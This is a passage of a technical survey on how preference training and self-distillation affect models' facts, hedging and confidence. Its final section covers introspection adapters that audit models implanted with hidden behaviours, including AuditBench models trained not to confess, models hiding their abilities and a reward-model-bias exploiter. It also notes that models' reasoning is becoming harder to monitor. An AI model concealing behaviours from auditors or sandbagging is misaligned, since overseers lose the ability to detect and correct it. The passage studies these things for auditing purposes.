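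Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall in the probability of chosen responses likelihood displacement. They showed that it can happen even with one prompt and one-word answers. They first fine-tuned small models to give the preferred word, then used DPO to train them to prefer it to another. With OLMo-1B, training to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 85% to 1% at its lowest point, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". With Llama-3-8B, training to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" cut the probability of "Sure" from 98% to 39%, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely.

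They explain this by how a model scores words. The model compares its internal state with a list of numbers for each word, and the words whose lists fit best become most likely. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the state in the direction found by subtracting the list for "Never" from the list for "No". Much of what the two words have in common cancels out, and the remaining direction may fit "Yes" better than "No". For longer responses, displacement also depends on how similar the two responses are in the model's internal representation. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also identifies similarity between paired responses as a cause.

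In one test, Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on such requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs that their similarity score ranked highest prevented the drop. Training a model to prefer careful answers can therefore make it less careful, and the training loss would not show this.

Displacement seems to conflict with the case for minimal revisions, because light editing makes the chosen and rejected responses similar. In CLAIR's pairs, the two responses share 43% of their distinct tokens on average, compared with 24% when the stronger model writes a fresh answer. Razin and colleagues found that measures based on shared tokens do not predict displacement well, so this overlap alone doesn't prove that training on CLAIR causes it. But displacement would produce the pattern in the June results, where DPO did poorly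 on CLAIR and APO-zero did well.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also tracked probabilities on 100 pairs per dataset that they had kept out of training. Early in training, DPO behaved like APO-zero, which kept both responses most probable, but it then moved towards APO-down, which made both less probable. In the notation used earlier for DPO, the APO-zero loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}}=-\,\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)\big)+\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)$$

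This loss would hardly distinguish results A and B in the bridge example, because $\sigma$ is almost a straight line over such small changes. The loss matters more for long responses, whose probabilities can change by much larger factors. DPO pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with the same weight. APO-zero weights each separately, so once the rejected response is very unlikely, the downward push fades and the upward push can continue.

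### Where the lost probability goes

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a squeezing effect, in which training that makes one answer less likely shifts probability mainly to whichever other answer was already most likely. The effect is strongest when the rejected answer was unlikely to begin with.

The table shows the effect of one training step on the bridge question, again assuming that the policy can adjust each score separately. In the second and third columns, the step only pushes one answer down. In the last column, a DPO step also pushes "1907" up.

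| Answer | Before | Against "1912" | Against "I don't know" | "1907" preferred to "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1912" | 60% | 43.9% | 70.8% | 62.5% |
| "1910" | 30% | 44.2% | 26.2% | 31.2% |
| "I don't know" | 9% | 10.8% | 2.3% | 3.4% |
| "1907" | 1% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 2.8% |

Pushing down the most likely answer, "1912", moves most of its lost probability to the other wrong year and a little to the hedge, "I don't know". Pushing down the hedge makes "1912" even more likely and the true year less likely. The DPO step avoids this squeezing because its upward and downward pushes cancel for the two answers outside the pair. About two thirds of the probability that the hedge loses still goes to the two wrong years, because they were more likely to begin with. Further training on the same question would eventually teach the policy to answer "1907". But if only the push against hedging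 carries over to other questions, the policy's most likely guesses will gain most there too.

The pushes cancel exactly only where the preceding words are the same in both responses. Once two longer responses diverge, this is no longer the case, and squeezing can occur. Ren and Sutherland observed squeezing in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 pairs from public datasets. During DPO, every type of response they tracked became less likely, including the chosen responses and paraphrases of them. Meanwhile, the log-likelihood of the text formed by taking the model's most likely word at each step rose from −113 to −63.

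In their experiments, other models or people had written both responses, so the rejected ones were often unlikely from the start. With a corrector, the policy writes the rejected response itself, so that response starts out likely, and pushing down a likely response spreads probability more widely. Squeezing should therefore be mild at first and grow as training makes the rejected response unlikely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) addresses this later stage by weakening the push against a rejected response once it has become very unlikely.

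Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing explains one kind of failure they count as hallucination, in which a model keeps repeating simple phrases. In another kind, which they trace to fine-tuning, the model answers one question with phrases or facts from the answer to another. As they fine-tuned a model, the probability that it would answer a question with the chosen answer to a different training question kept rising. They measured probabilities and did not count false statements, but the result matters for recipes that fine-tune on corrections before DPO, because a date that the corrector supplied for one person could become a more likely guess for someone else.

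### Does it matter who wrote the chosen response?

*Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) compared a stronger model's corrections with the policy's own. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, solved mathematics problems step by step, and the researchers located the first wrong step in each failed solution. In one version of the data, GPT-4 rewrote that step. In the other, the policy tried again from the last correct step, and the researchers kept the next step from an attempt that reached the known answer.

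The policy started at 54.8% on MATH, a test of 5,000 problems. Training with GPT-4's steps raised its score to 55.1%, and training with its own steps raised it to 55.8%. The two results differ by about 35 problems, so chance could account for some of the gap. Lai and colleagues also state that the policy's own steps work better than steps written by humans, but they report a comparison only with GPT-4's. They give the same explanation as Yang and colleagues, that DPO struggles to learn text the policy is very unlikely to write.

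Other studies also support training on the policy's own text. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared many training methods and found that sampling from the policy during training, or pushing down the probability of some responses, generally works better than doing neither. DPO on a corrector's revisions does only the second.

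*CroCo* (2026) tested the source of the data more directly. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings after preference training on its own responses. When the same procedure used responses from a smaller model, aya-3B, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero. Those responses had worked well for training aya-3B itself, so *CroCo* attributes the difference to which model wrote the responses rather than to their quality. But responses that improve a 3-billion-parameter model may be too weak to teach a 9-billion-parameter one, and a corrector is normally stronger than the policy.

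D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' data are similarly ambiguous. Training on pairs of the policy's own answers worked better than training on pairs written by other models, but those other models were mostly weaker. Their best result came from training on GPT4-turbo's revisions, which were off-policy, with a loss that raises the revisions' probability. Using another model's text therefore seems to hinder DPO without making learning impossible, although *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) repeats Yang and colleagues' claim that DPO can't learn responses the reference policy would never generate.

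### The quality of the chosen response and the gap within the pair

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* reports that the result depends most on the quality of the chosen responses. In its experiments, varying the chosen response from moderate to high quality, with the worst response kept as the rejected one, had a much larger effect than making the rejected response worse, with the best available response kept as the chosen one.

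The same study argues that DPO comes close to fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone when those responses are fixed and the rejected ones come from the policy. If so, Gekhman and colleagues' findings about fine-tuning on unknown facts would apply almost directly to DPO on a corrector's revisions. The study tests this with online DPO, which takes new samples from the policy during training. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues sampled the rejected answers only once, and their results don't fit the approximation. With the stronger model's fresh answers as the chosen responses, fine-tuning raised the score on the June questions by 2.45 points, while DPO lowered it by 5.

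Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, gave more importance to the gap between the two responses. They took a public preference dataset, removed all responses from models about as good as the ones they were training or better, and trained on the rest. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the chosen responses lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while training the original model with DPO on the pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5. A model can therefore improve by learning how a weak response differs from a weaker one, even if copying the weak response would make it worse.

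They also used this approach in a full training recipe. Starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model as Tülu 3, a leading open recipe, they replaced the chosen responses, which had been selected from strong models, with responses from a 3-billion-parameter model, and used responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the rejected ones. The resulting model matched Tülu 3 on 11 benchmarks. The chosen responses still couldn't be much worse than the policy's own, but as long as they met that condition, the size of the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses mattered most.

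Under both accounts, better chosen responses help when the rejected ones stay the same, because improving the chosen responses also widens the gap. The accounts differ on what happens when the chosen responses stay the same and the rejected ones get worse.

Geng and colleagues ran a simpler experiment that is more directly relevant to confidence. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on responses that differed in the number of sections with bold headings. Before training, the model wrote 5.9 such sections per response.

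| Training | Chosen response | Rejected response | Sections written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 3 sections | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 2 sections | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 sections | 3 sections | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 3 sections | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning moved the model towards the example it saw. DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between the paired responses and far past both, until nearly every word was a heading. When the pairs were reversed, the model wrote fewer sections than either response contained. DPO can therefore exaggerate a stylistic difference far beyond the training examples, at least when the difference is simple and has the same direction in every pair.

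### Facts and tone

These results support two predictions about training on a corrector's revisions. The first is that DPO teaches the policy few of the unfamiliar facts in the revisions. After training on CLAIR's pairs, the models still gave the original answers a higher probability than the revisions. Like the result for Yang and colleagues' image descriptions, this comparison measures whole responses, so it is still an inference that the policy learned few of the facts in the revisions.

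As with image descriptions, fine-tuning on the revisions first would remove this protection against unsupported facts. APO-zero would weaken it by making the chosen text more likely. APO-zero also gave the best result in D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' tests, so a developer who picks methods by benchmark score may well lose some of the protection.

The other prediction is that general features of the revisions transfer even when their facts don't. There is some evidence of this for length. After DPO on CLAIR's pairs, the policy's answers to a separate set of requests were 966 characters longer on average, even though the researchers had discarded revisions that changed the length too much. With APO-zero, they were 520 characters longer. It is unclear how much of either increase came from the revisions, since DPO on pairs of the policy's own answers also added 341 characters.

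There is also evidence that a stronger model's style spreads from one answer to another. Ren and Sutherland found that fine-tuning on one ChatGPT response strongly affected the probability of other ChatGPT responses, regardless of their meaning. They suggest that such a model has favourite phrases that work like a fingerprint. If a corrector's style includes unhedged statements, the policy could learn these too.

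The best evidence on specificity is still Lin and colleagues' experiment with passage-based biographies, in which the policy apparently learned to give more detail without learning the underlying facts.

Certainty of tone should transfer in the same way, but nobody has measured this for a corrector's revisions. Like bold headings, hedges are easy to recognize and occur across many subjects. Judging by Geng and colleagues' reversed pairs, if a corrector regularly cuts three hedges to two, the policy could end up with fewer than two. Their experiment isolated a single feature, whereas real revisions change several things at once. A corrector without an answer key may sometimes add a hedge where the policy was too sure, but one with the key has much less reason to, so the difference in tone would be more consistent and DPO could exaggerate it more.

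## Mathematics taught by a teacher that has seen the solution

No one has yet measured how a corrector's revisions affect a policy's hedging, but researchers have counted expressions of doubt in a related kind of training, in which a model learns mathematics from a copy of itself that has read the solution. Unlike in the birthday and street sign examples, the answer to a mathematics problem follows from the question, so a model that doesn't know the answer can often work it out. It tends to use words such as "wait" and "maybe" while it does.

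### How a model teaches itself

Robert and Qader describe the basic method, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), step by step. The policy, here called the student, receives a problem and writes an attempt of at most 1,024 tokens. The teacher is a frozen copy of the same model. Its prompt contains the problem, the reference solution and an instruction to reason towards the answer in its own way, followed by the student's attempt. The teacher writes nothing. At every position in the attempt, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The loss is

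$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} D(T_t, S_t)$$

Here $T_t$ is the teacher's prediction for position $t$, made from the problem $x$, the solution $c$ and the student's attempt up to that point, $y_{<t}$. $S_t$ is the student's prediction, made without $c$. $|y|$ is the length of the attempt, and $D$ measures how far apart the two predictions are, usually as a KL divergence. Suppose the student gives "Wait" a 20% chance of coming next and the teacher gives it 4%. The update makes "Wait" less likely at that point, whether or not the student needed to stop and think.

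A different group proposed self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO) within days of OPSD. SDPO gives the teacher feedback, such as the error message from running the student's code, or an earlier correct attempt. It also lets the teacher change slowly during training.

Neither method uses preference pairs, because nobody writes a chosen response. DPO compares two whole responses, so the policy has to learn which words made the difference, whereas self-distillation sets a target for every token of the student's own text. Because the text is its own, the student rarely has to learn improbable, off-policy text. Self-distillation also moves the policy towards the frozen copy, while DPO uses that copy to limit how far the policy moves. But in both self-distillation and key-informed correction, a model that has seen the answer determines which words become more likely, and the student must later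 produce those words without having seen the answer.

### Doubt with and without the solution

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how much doubt a model expresses when it has a solution to read. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that reasons at length before answering, and 100 problems that it solved in one to four of eight attempts. They counted how often it used ten words: wait, hmm, perhaps, maybe, actually, alternatively, seems, might, likely and check. The last column of the table is the average count divided by the average length.

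| What the model could read | Correct | Tokens | Words of doubt | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Also the final write-up of a correct solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Also a response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Also the full solution with all its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

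When the teacher could see the full solution, its responses expressed 95% less doubt, mostly because they were much shorter. Doubt per 1,000 tokens fell by two thirds.

The second row shows that access to the right answer doesn't by itself remove doubt. The write-up more than doubled the model's accuracy, but the model still wrote almost as much and hesitated almost as often. It stopped expressing doubt when it had a whole line of reasoning to follow. A corrector with only a short reference answer might keep more doubt than one with a worked solution, although a strong corrector can often supply the reasoning itself.

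### Training on the confident solutions

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned one copy of the model on 800 correct responses written without guidance, and another on 800 correct responses written with the full solution in view. They tested both copies without guidance on four sets of mathematics problems. The two AIME competitions are the hardest. Scores are percentages.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
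|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| Unguided responses | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| Guided responses | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

This is their most relevant experiment for fine-tuning a policy on corrections. The same model wrote both sets of responses and every response was correct, so neither wrong answers nor another model's style can explain the loss. The guided responses differed because the model had seen the solution when it wrote them. They were also only about a sixth as long, which matters for interpreting the result.

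They next ran SDPO on about 14,000 problems, giving the teacher correct solutions. For comparison, they used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several attempts at each problem and reinforces the successful ones. GRPO raised the DeepSeek model's score on AIME 2024 slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. SDPO with full solutions cut the score by about 40% of its starting value. When the teacher received only the final write-ups, the score still fell, but by less. With SDPO, Qwen3-8B also lost about 12% of its score, and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B lost about 46%.

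The models trained with SDPO expressed less doubt on their own. Kim and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 count every expression of uncertainty, to avoid relying on a fixed list of words. The average was 21.4 per response before training, 24.4 after GRPO and 9.2 after SDPO.

One example shows a model becoming wrongly certain. The task is to count the ways to fill a grid with six digits so that its rows and columns add up to given totals. The model trained with GRPO checked its work repeatedly, found a constraint linking the columns, and correctly concluded, "I think the correct answer is 45". The model trained with SDPO missed that constraint, tested its reasoning on the one example given in the problem, and stated that all 1,000 of its configurations were valid.

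The effect can also compound when the teacher changes with the student. Kim and colleagues mostly kept the teacher frozen, but when they let it slowly follow the student, responses shortened faster and accuracy fell further. They suggest that as the student becomes more confident, so does the teacher, which then makes the student even more confident. A developer who repeatedly trains a corrector on the policy's latest outputs could create a similar loop.

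### Is the lost doubt to blame?

Kim and colleagues tested whether losing these words causes the damage. They trained the DeepSeek model with GRPO but penalized the ten words, even in correct attempts. The model's responses became shorter and its accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO.

This shows that the model uses the words for something, but it is weaker evidence about expressed confidence because several of the words also introduce further work. "Check" comes before a check and "alternatively" before a second method, so penalizing these words also discourages those steps. Penalizing ten equally common neutral words would show how much of the loss comes from disrupting the text.

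Length is a serious confound in all these experiments. A hard competition problem may need thousands of tokens, and a model that has learned to stop after 2,000 will fail it regardless of its tone. Kim and colleagues tried to restore the doubt by prompting the teacher to write a full, detailed solution with as much uncertainty as possible. By my calculation from their figures, this raised words of doubt from 4.7 to about 10 per 1,000 tokens, but responses still averaged only 3,098 tokens, which suggests that length matters a great deal.

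Training with this teacher still greatly reduced accuracy. The doubt the teacher was asked to express may also have reflected no real uncertainty, since the teacher already had the solution.

Two other studies found a decline in expressions of doubt that shorter responses can't fully explain. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found that students of an informed teacher used fewer words of checking, backtracking and hedging, even after correcting for length. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen3 with the models' long reasoning mode switched off. Average response length more than doubled, but the share of the 4-billion-parameter model's responses that contained "wait" fell from 31.6% to 18.2%. Average accuracy across the three sizes barely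 changed, from 15.8% to 15.2%, so losing these words doesn't always do much harm.

None of these counts measures calibration, because a model can write "maybe" twenty times and then state a wrong answer with complete confidence, or reason without hesitation and then report 60% confidence that matches its accuracy. Kim and colleagues come closer by measuring entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. After SDPO, the DeepSeek model's average entropy fell from 0.378 to 0.248, and its accuracy on new problems also fell. One would expect both changes in a model learning unsupported confidence, but low next-token entropy does not imply high confidence in the answer. Robert and Qader also cite a study in which a self-distilled model had higher entropy than one trained with GRPO but produced a narrower range of solutions.

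### Does the solution cause it, or distillation itself?

Some uncertainty disappears even when the teacher has no privileged information. Robert and Qader describe an experiment on ordinary distillation, in which a student learns from a separate teacher model that is given the same prompt. About 18.5% of the teacher's tokens were high-entropy, meaning that several continuations were plausible, compared with 6.8% of the student's. The usual loss for this kind of training, reverse KL divergence, rewards the student for settling on just one of the teacher's likely continuations. To counter this, the researchers added a forward KL term at the teacher's high-entropy tokens, which trains the student to cover all the plausible continuations.

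Kaur and colleagues ran the comparison that best isolates the effect of showing the teacher the solution. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with the larger Qwen3-8B as its teacher, once with the solution in the teacher's prompt and once without. They measured average accuracy on three competitions, with sixteen attempts at each problem.

| Teacher | Solution in the teacher's prompt | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
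| None (before training) | – | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 35.0% |
| Frozen copy of the student | Yes | 30.8% |

Adding the solution turned a gain into a loss. The training attempts had the same 4,096-token limit in every case, so that limit alone can't explain the difference.

After reading the solution, the teacher wrote much shorter responses and still solved at least as many problems as before. The students learned to write shorter responses more reliably than they learned to solve the problems. When responses were limited to about 8,000 tokens or fewer, where brevity is useful, the trained students matched or outperformed the untrained models. At limits of 32,000 tokens and above, the trained students matched or underperformed the untrained models. The street-sign policy similarly learned to name a street for every photograph without learning to identify the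 right one.

### What an informed teacher rewards

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information*, explain this by looking at the training signal for single tokens. With a reverse KL loss, the signal for token $y_t$ is

$$u_t=\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,c,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to the token, and the token's score $u_t$ is its pointwise mutual information with the solution $c$. The score is positive if reading the solution makes the token more likely and negative if less likely. In the earlier example, "Wait" falls from 20% to 4%, so its score is about −1.6. If "So" rises from 50% to 66% at the same point, its score is about +0.3.

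In one model's scored attempts at AIME problems, the words with high scores included "Given", "Assign" and "holds", which follow easily once the solution is known. "Wait", "Let", "Maybe" and "Alternatively" had strongly negative scores. Some negative scores are inevitable, because the average score of tokens drawn from the student's own predictions can never be above zero. Which words score lowest is therefore more informative than the presence of negative scores.

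A teacher that has read the solution consistently penalizes "Wait", even though knowing the answer should lead it to interrupt a student who has gone wrong. If reading the solution only revealed a hidden fact, the teacher's predictions would equal the student's when averaged over all the solutions the student considers possible, weighted by their probability. Some solutions would then have to make "Wait" more likely. The consistent drop suggests that the prompt also changes what kind of writer the model imitates, from someone searching for a solution to someone who has already read it. This is the distinction between the name and the tone in the street-sign example, and it would apply to any corrector who writes with the answer key in view.

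Shen and colleagues tested their account by reversing the self-distillation signal. They trained five models with GRPO's reward for correct answers and added either the usual signal or its opposite. Every model did worse with the usual signal than with GRPO alone, and 2.1 to 11.5 points better with the reversed signal. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy across five tests was 57.4% with GRPO alone, 30.6% with the usual signal added, and 65.7% with the reversed signal added.

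This result is good evidence that the usual signal often pushes the model in the wrong direction in mathematics. It doesn't show that words of doubt are what matter, because the reversal also penalizes words that the solution makes likely and may help by keeping the model's attempts varied. The researchers also report each method at the checkpoint with its best average test score, which inflates all the figures. Reversal isn't safe without other guidance. The researchers kept the reward for correct answers and switched off the reversed signal whenever the teacher's predictions became too certain.

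### Where confident teaching works

In chemistry, tool use and programming, self-distillation has made models more accurate and less hesitant. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench v6, Robert and Qader report 48.8% for SDPO and 41.2% for GRPO. Kim and colleagues accept these results and attribute the difference from their own mathematics results to how closely the test resembles the training data. The 2,400 chemistry questions come in only six types, which appear in both training and testing. The model trains and is tested on the same 131 programming problems, though the final test includes hidden cases. In the mathematics experiments, the test problems were new and of more varied kinds.

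They tested this explanation by training Qwen3-8B on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With 128 or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems, with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, the shorter responses began to hurt even the training score. SDPO reduced performance on new problems most when the training set was smallest. By contrast, models trained with GRPO on more problems wrote longer responses and did better on new ones.

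This fits the distinction between supported and unsupported confidence. A student that has practised six types of question has good reason to stop hesitating over them, and an informed teacher helps it stop. The confidence becomes a problem when it carries over to questions the student has not learned to answer. But the comparison between subjects does not isolate this effect, because chemistry and programming also differ from competition mathematics in how much searching they require.

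The effect also depends on the type of model. Kaur and colleagues found that self-distillation with full solutions lowered the competition scores of all five thinking models they tested (models trained to reason at length before they answer) by 0.8 to 6.4 points. On Countdown, a number puzzle, two ordinary instruction-following models improved by only 0.6 points each, and one of the two matching thinking models improved by 1.6.

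They suggest that thinking models have more doubt to lose. They call a position a fork if even the most likely next token has a probability below 25%, which leaves several ways for the reasoning to go. When they added the full solution to a thinking model's prompt, the median share of forks dropped from about 8.3% to 3.5%. For an instruction-following model, it stayed near 6%. If an ordinary model already rarely doubled back, a teacher that has seen the solution has little doubt to remove.

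Some early gains from OPSD in mathematics may have had little to do with the teacher seeing the solution. Kim and colleagues point out that the original study turned thinking mode on for the teacher and off for the student, so the student could learn to deliberate more from the teacher. Li and colleagues tested this on three sizes of Qwen3. The mismatched setup raised average accuracy from 53.5% to 56.2%, and accuracy still reached 55.4% when the teacher didn't have the solution. About 70% of the gain therefore didn't depend on the solution.

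### Answers, solutions and hints

If seeing the solution causes the problem, a developer could show the teacher less of it. *DOPD* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of extra information. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model taught a 1.7-billion-parameter one, and GPT-5.4 prepared the hints. The scores are for C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, and LiveBench, a general test.

| Extra information | C-Eval | LiveBench |
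|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0 | 39.4 |
| Final answer | 59.5 | 36.7 |
| Steps, with each one carried out | 63.1 | 38.9 |
| Steps, without carrying them out | 71.3 | 49.8 |
| Summarized hints | 65.8 | 43.6 |

Providing the final answer was worse than providing no extra information. On C-Eval, the student ended slightly below the 60.4 it had scored before training. Hints that divided the problem into steps without solving them helped most. Yu and colleagues argue that these hints show the student how to work through a problem, while a final answer gives it a result to copy.

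This is a reason for caution about correctors with an answer key, because the key often contains only a short reference answer. But neither test is a mathematics benchmark, and the results come from Yu and colleagues' own method, which they built around hints without worked steps. The method gives the same hints to a copy of the student and uses the differences between the teacher and the copy to decide how strongly to train on each token. When they gave hints only to the teacher and trained on all tokens equally, the student improved at first, then got worse as its entropy collapsed.

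In mathematics experiments, Kaur and colleagues found that showing the teacher only the final answer did less harm than showing it the full solution, but Li and colleagues found the reverse. With training attempts of up to 1,024 tokens, the average score of Li and colleagues' five models fell by 5.0 points when the teacher saw only the answer and by 1.0 when it saw the full solution. The two groups used different losses and training lengths, and Li and colleagues show that both affect the results.

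Li and colleagues' control results are harder to explain by the solution's content. When the teacher saw a worked solution to an unrelated problem, scores also fell by 1.0 point. However, when attempts were limited to 256 tokens, the real solution raised scores by 0.9 points, while the unrelated one lowered them by 0.7. The researchers then gave teachers wrong final answers in place of right ones. With wrong answers chosen in two different ways, Qwen3-1.7B scored 42.2% and 40.8% after training, compared with 39.9% with right answers. OLMo-3-7B-Think scored 58.9% and 56.9% with wrong answers and 57.4% with right ones. If the damage came from leaking correct answers, wrong ones should have had a clearly different effect. Much of what the student learns may come from the form of the teacher's prompt.

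### A critic that rewrites only the wrong step

The method in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) comes closest to the work of a corrector. It replaces the reference solution in the teacher's prompt with a critique by QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model. QwQ-32B goes through the student's attempt step by step and identifies the most important step, such as the earliest error, an unjustified claim or the point where the student stopped too soon. If that step is wrong, QwQ-32B corrects it in the student's style and notation, and it leaves the sound steps alone.

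According to Robert and Qader, students trained this way scored 5.27 points higher than students whose teacher saw the reference solution, and 16.11 points higher than students trained with GRPO. They also report that a reference solution changed the teacher's predictions throughout the attempt, even where the student was right, while the critique changed them mainly at the faulty step. This agrees with D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' finding that models learn more from light revisions than from fresh answers.

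The critique only informs the teacher, so the student never trains to imitate the critic's sentence. In preference training, by contrast, the corrected sentence becomes the chosen response, along with whatever confidence the corrector gave it. The reported gains are in accuracy, so they don't show whether the student still expresses doubt. A critic that marks a hesitant guess as correct may still lead the teacher to treat the hesitation as unnecessary.

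### Can the student reconstruct what the teacher saw?

Robert and Qader's rule, that privileged information helps only if the student can reconstruct it at test time, would explain several of these results. A student can learn to divide a problem into steps, but it can't look up the final answer. They rank final answers and full solutions as riskier than plans, critiques and feedback, but acknowledge that the evidence only partly supports this order.

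The rule is less clear in mathematics than for the blurred street sign, where the imitation gap is permanent. Every solution follows from its problem, so a student can in principle always reconstruct it. Kim and colleagues used 100 problems that the model sometimes solved unaided, yet reading the solutions removed most of its doubt.

Timing may explain this. A student that would find the answer after 10,000 tokens has no grounds, after 500, for writing as if it knew the answer. It is more useful to judge the student's confidence by the support it has when it makes a statement. A teacher that has seen the solution can be confident from the first line, and the student learns to be confident just as early.

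The classification also depends heavily on judgement. Robert and Qader count error messages from running code as reconstructible, but at test time a student that can't run its code would have to predict the error by tracing the program. Li and colleagues' control conditions also fit the rule poorly. A student could not reconstruct a wrong answer or an unrelated solution from the problem. Yet scores with wrong answers were similar to or higher than scores with right ones, and the unrelated solution lowered average accuracy more than the real one only when training attempts were short.

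A fair test would measure, before training, how often the student can produce each hint, step or answer without help. Researchers could have it try each one several times, much as Yanuka and colleagues did with details in captions. They could then train on items with high and low success rates, keeping length and format the same, and compare both accuracy and calibration. If the rule is right, training on the items the student rarely produced should do the most harm.

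## Models trained to report hidden behaviours and internal states

Overconfidence is harder to detect in a model that reports hidden behaviours than in one that answers mathematics questions, where the answers are known. Developers train the reporting model on models whose behaviours they implanted, so they have an answer key, but then use it on models for which nobody has one. If training has taught it to report something every time, an auditor can't easily tell whether a given report is a discovery or a guess.

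Interest in such tools is growing because what models write may reveal less about them than it used to. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's researchers expect models to do more of their thinking outside their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

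### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to describe what they had learned in fine-tuning. They made 682 variants of one base model, usually Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, covering eight kinds of behaviour. One variant adds errors when a user asks it to fix spelling, another brings up tidal pools in any context, and another downplays fire risks. For most kinds, they instructed the base model to behave in the chosen way, kept the responses in which it did, and trained a variant on those responses without the instruction.

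They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights that they could attach to any variant, so that the variant would describe its own behaviour when asked whether it has any unusual characteristics. They first trained the adapter by ordinary fine-tuning on the true descriptions, changing only its weights. Because the questions are general, the adapter's description must come either from the variant's weights or from what such descriptions are usually like.

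The variants appear to contain the necessary information in an accessible form. On Qwen3-14B, adding one learned vector at a single layer made correct reports 2.4 times as common as with no adapter, and a minimal adapter at one layer did 69% as well as the full one. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter mostly brings out knowledge the model already has. If so, many of the true descriptions are supported assertions, unlike the one about Mia Holdner's birthday.

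Some of the training labels are probably unsupported. In one group of variants, only 6% to 15% of the training examples showed the behaviour, and some of these variants never showed it when tested, but the adapter still learned to report it. Leaving out these variants made no clear difference to adapters for Qwen3-14B. This is mildly reassuring about unsupported labels, but the test counted only correct reports, not false ones.

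### How the true description enters the preference pairs

Shenoy and colleagues set aside 10% of the behaviours for a DPO stage after fine-tuning. They attached the adapter to variants with these behaviours, which it had not seen in training, and sampled its reports. A language model given the true description scored each report from 1 to 10. They then added the true description as a response with a score of 10, and descriptions of unrelated behaviours as responses with a score of 1. Each preference pair had a chosen response that scored at least 7 and a rejected response that scored at least 2 points lower.

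This uses the answer key in two ways. If the adapter has written a good report, that report can be the chosen response, and the key is used only for grading. If none of its reports scores 7 or higher, the chosen response has to be the true description, which comes from the key. Training therefore relies most on text from the key for the variants that the adapter reads worst, and the descriptions of those variants are also the most likely to contain something it can't read.

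The scoring scale also affects what DPO can teach about caution. The judge gives 3 or 4 to a bland statement that could apply to any assistant, such as "I try to be helpful", and 1 or 2 to an invented behaviour. But a chosen response must score at least 7, so the pairs never teach the adapter to prefer a noncommittal answer to a false one, even though the judge scores it higher. The scale has no score for a report of finding nothing unusual, which would presumably be rejected in favour of the true description every time.

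### What the adapters found

Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapters on four sets of models built in other ways. The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of concerning behaviour, whose makers had also trained them not to confess. An investigating agent questioned each model using one auditing tool and made ten guesses about the model's behaviour.

| Models | Measurement | With adapter | Comparison |
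|---|---|---|---|
| AuditBench (56) | One of ten guesses is right | 59% | 53% with the next-best tool |
| Models that comply with encrypted harmful requests (9) | One of five guesses is right | 57.8% | – |
| Model that exploits the biases of reward models (1) | Implanted behaviours it admits, out of 52 | 16 | 2 without the adapter |
| Models that hide their abilities (2) | Responses that claim hidden abilities | 33.0% | 15.8% on other models |

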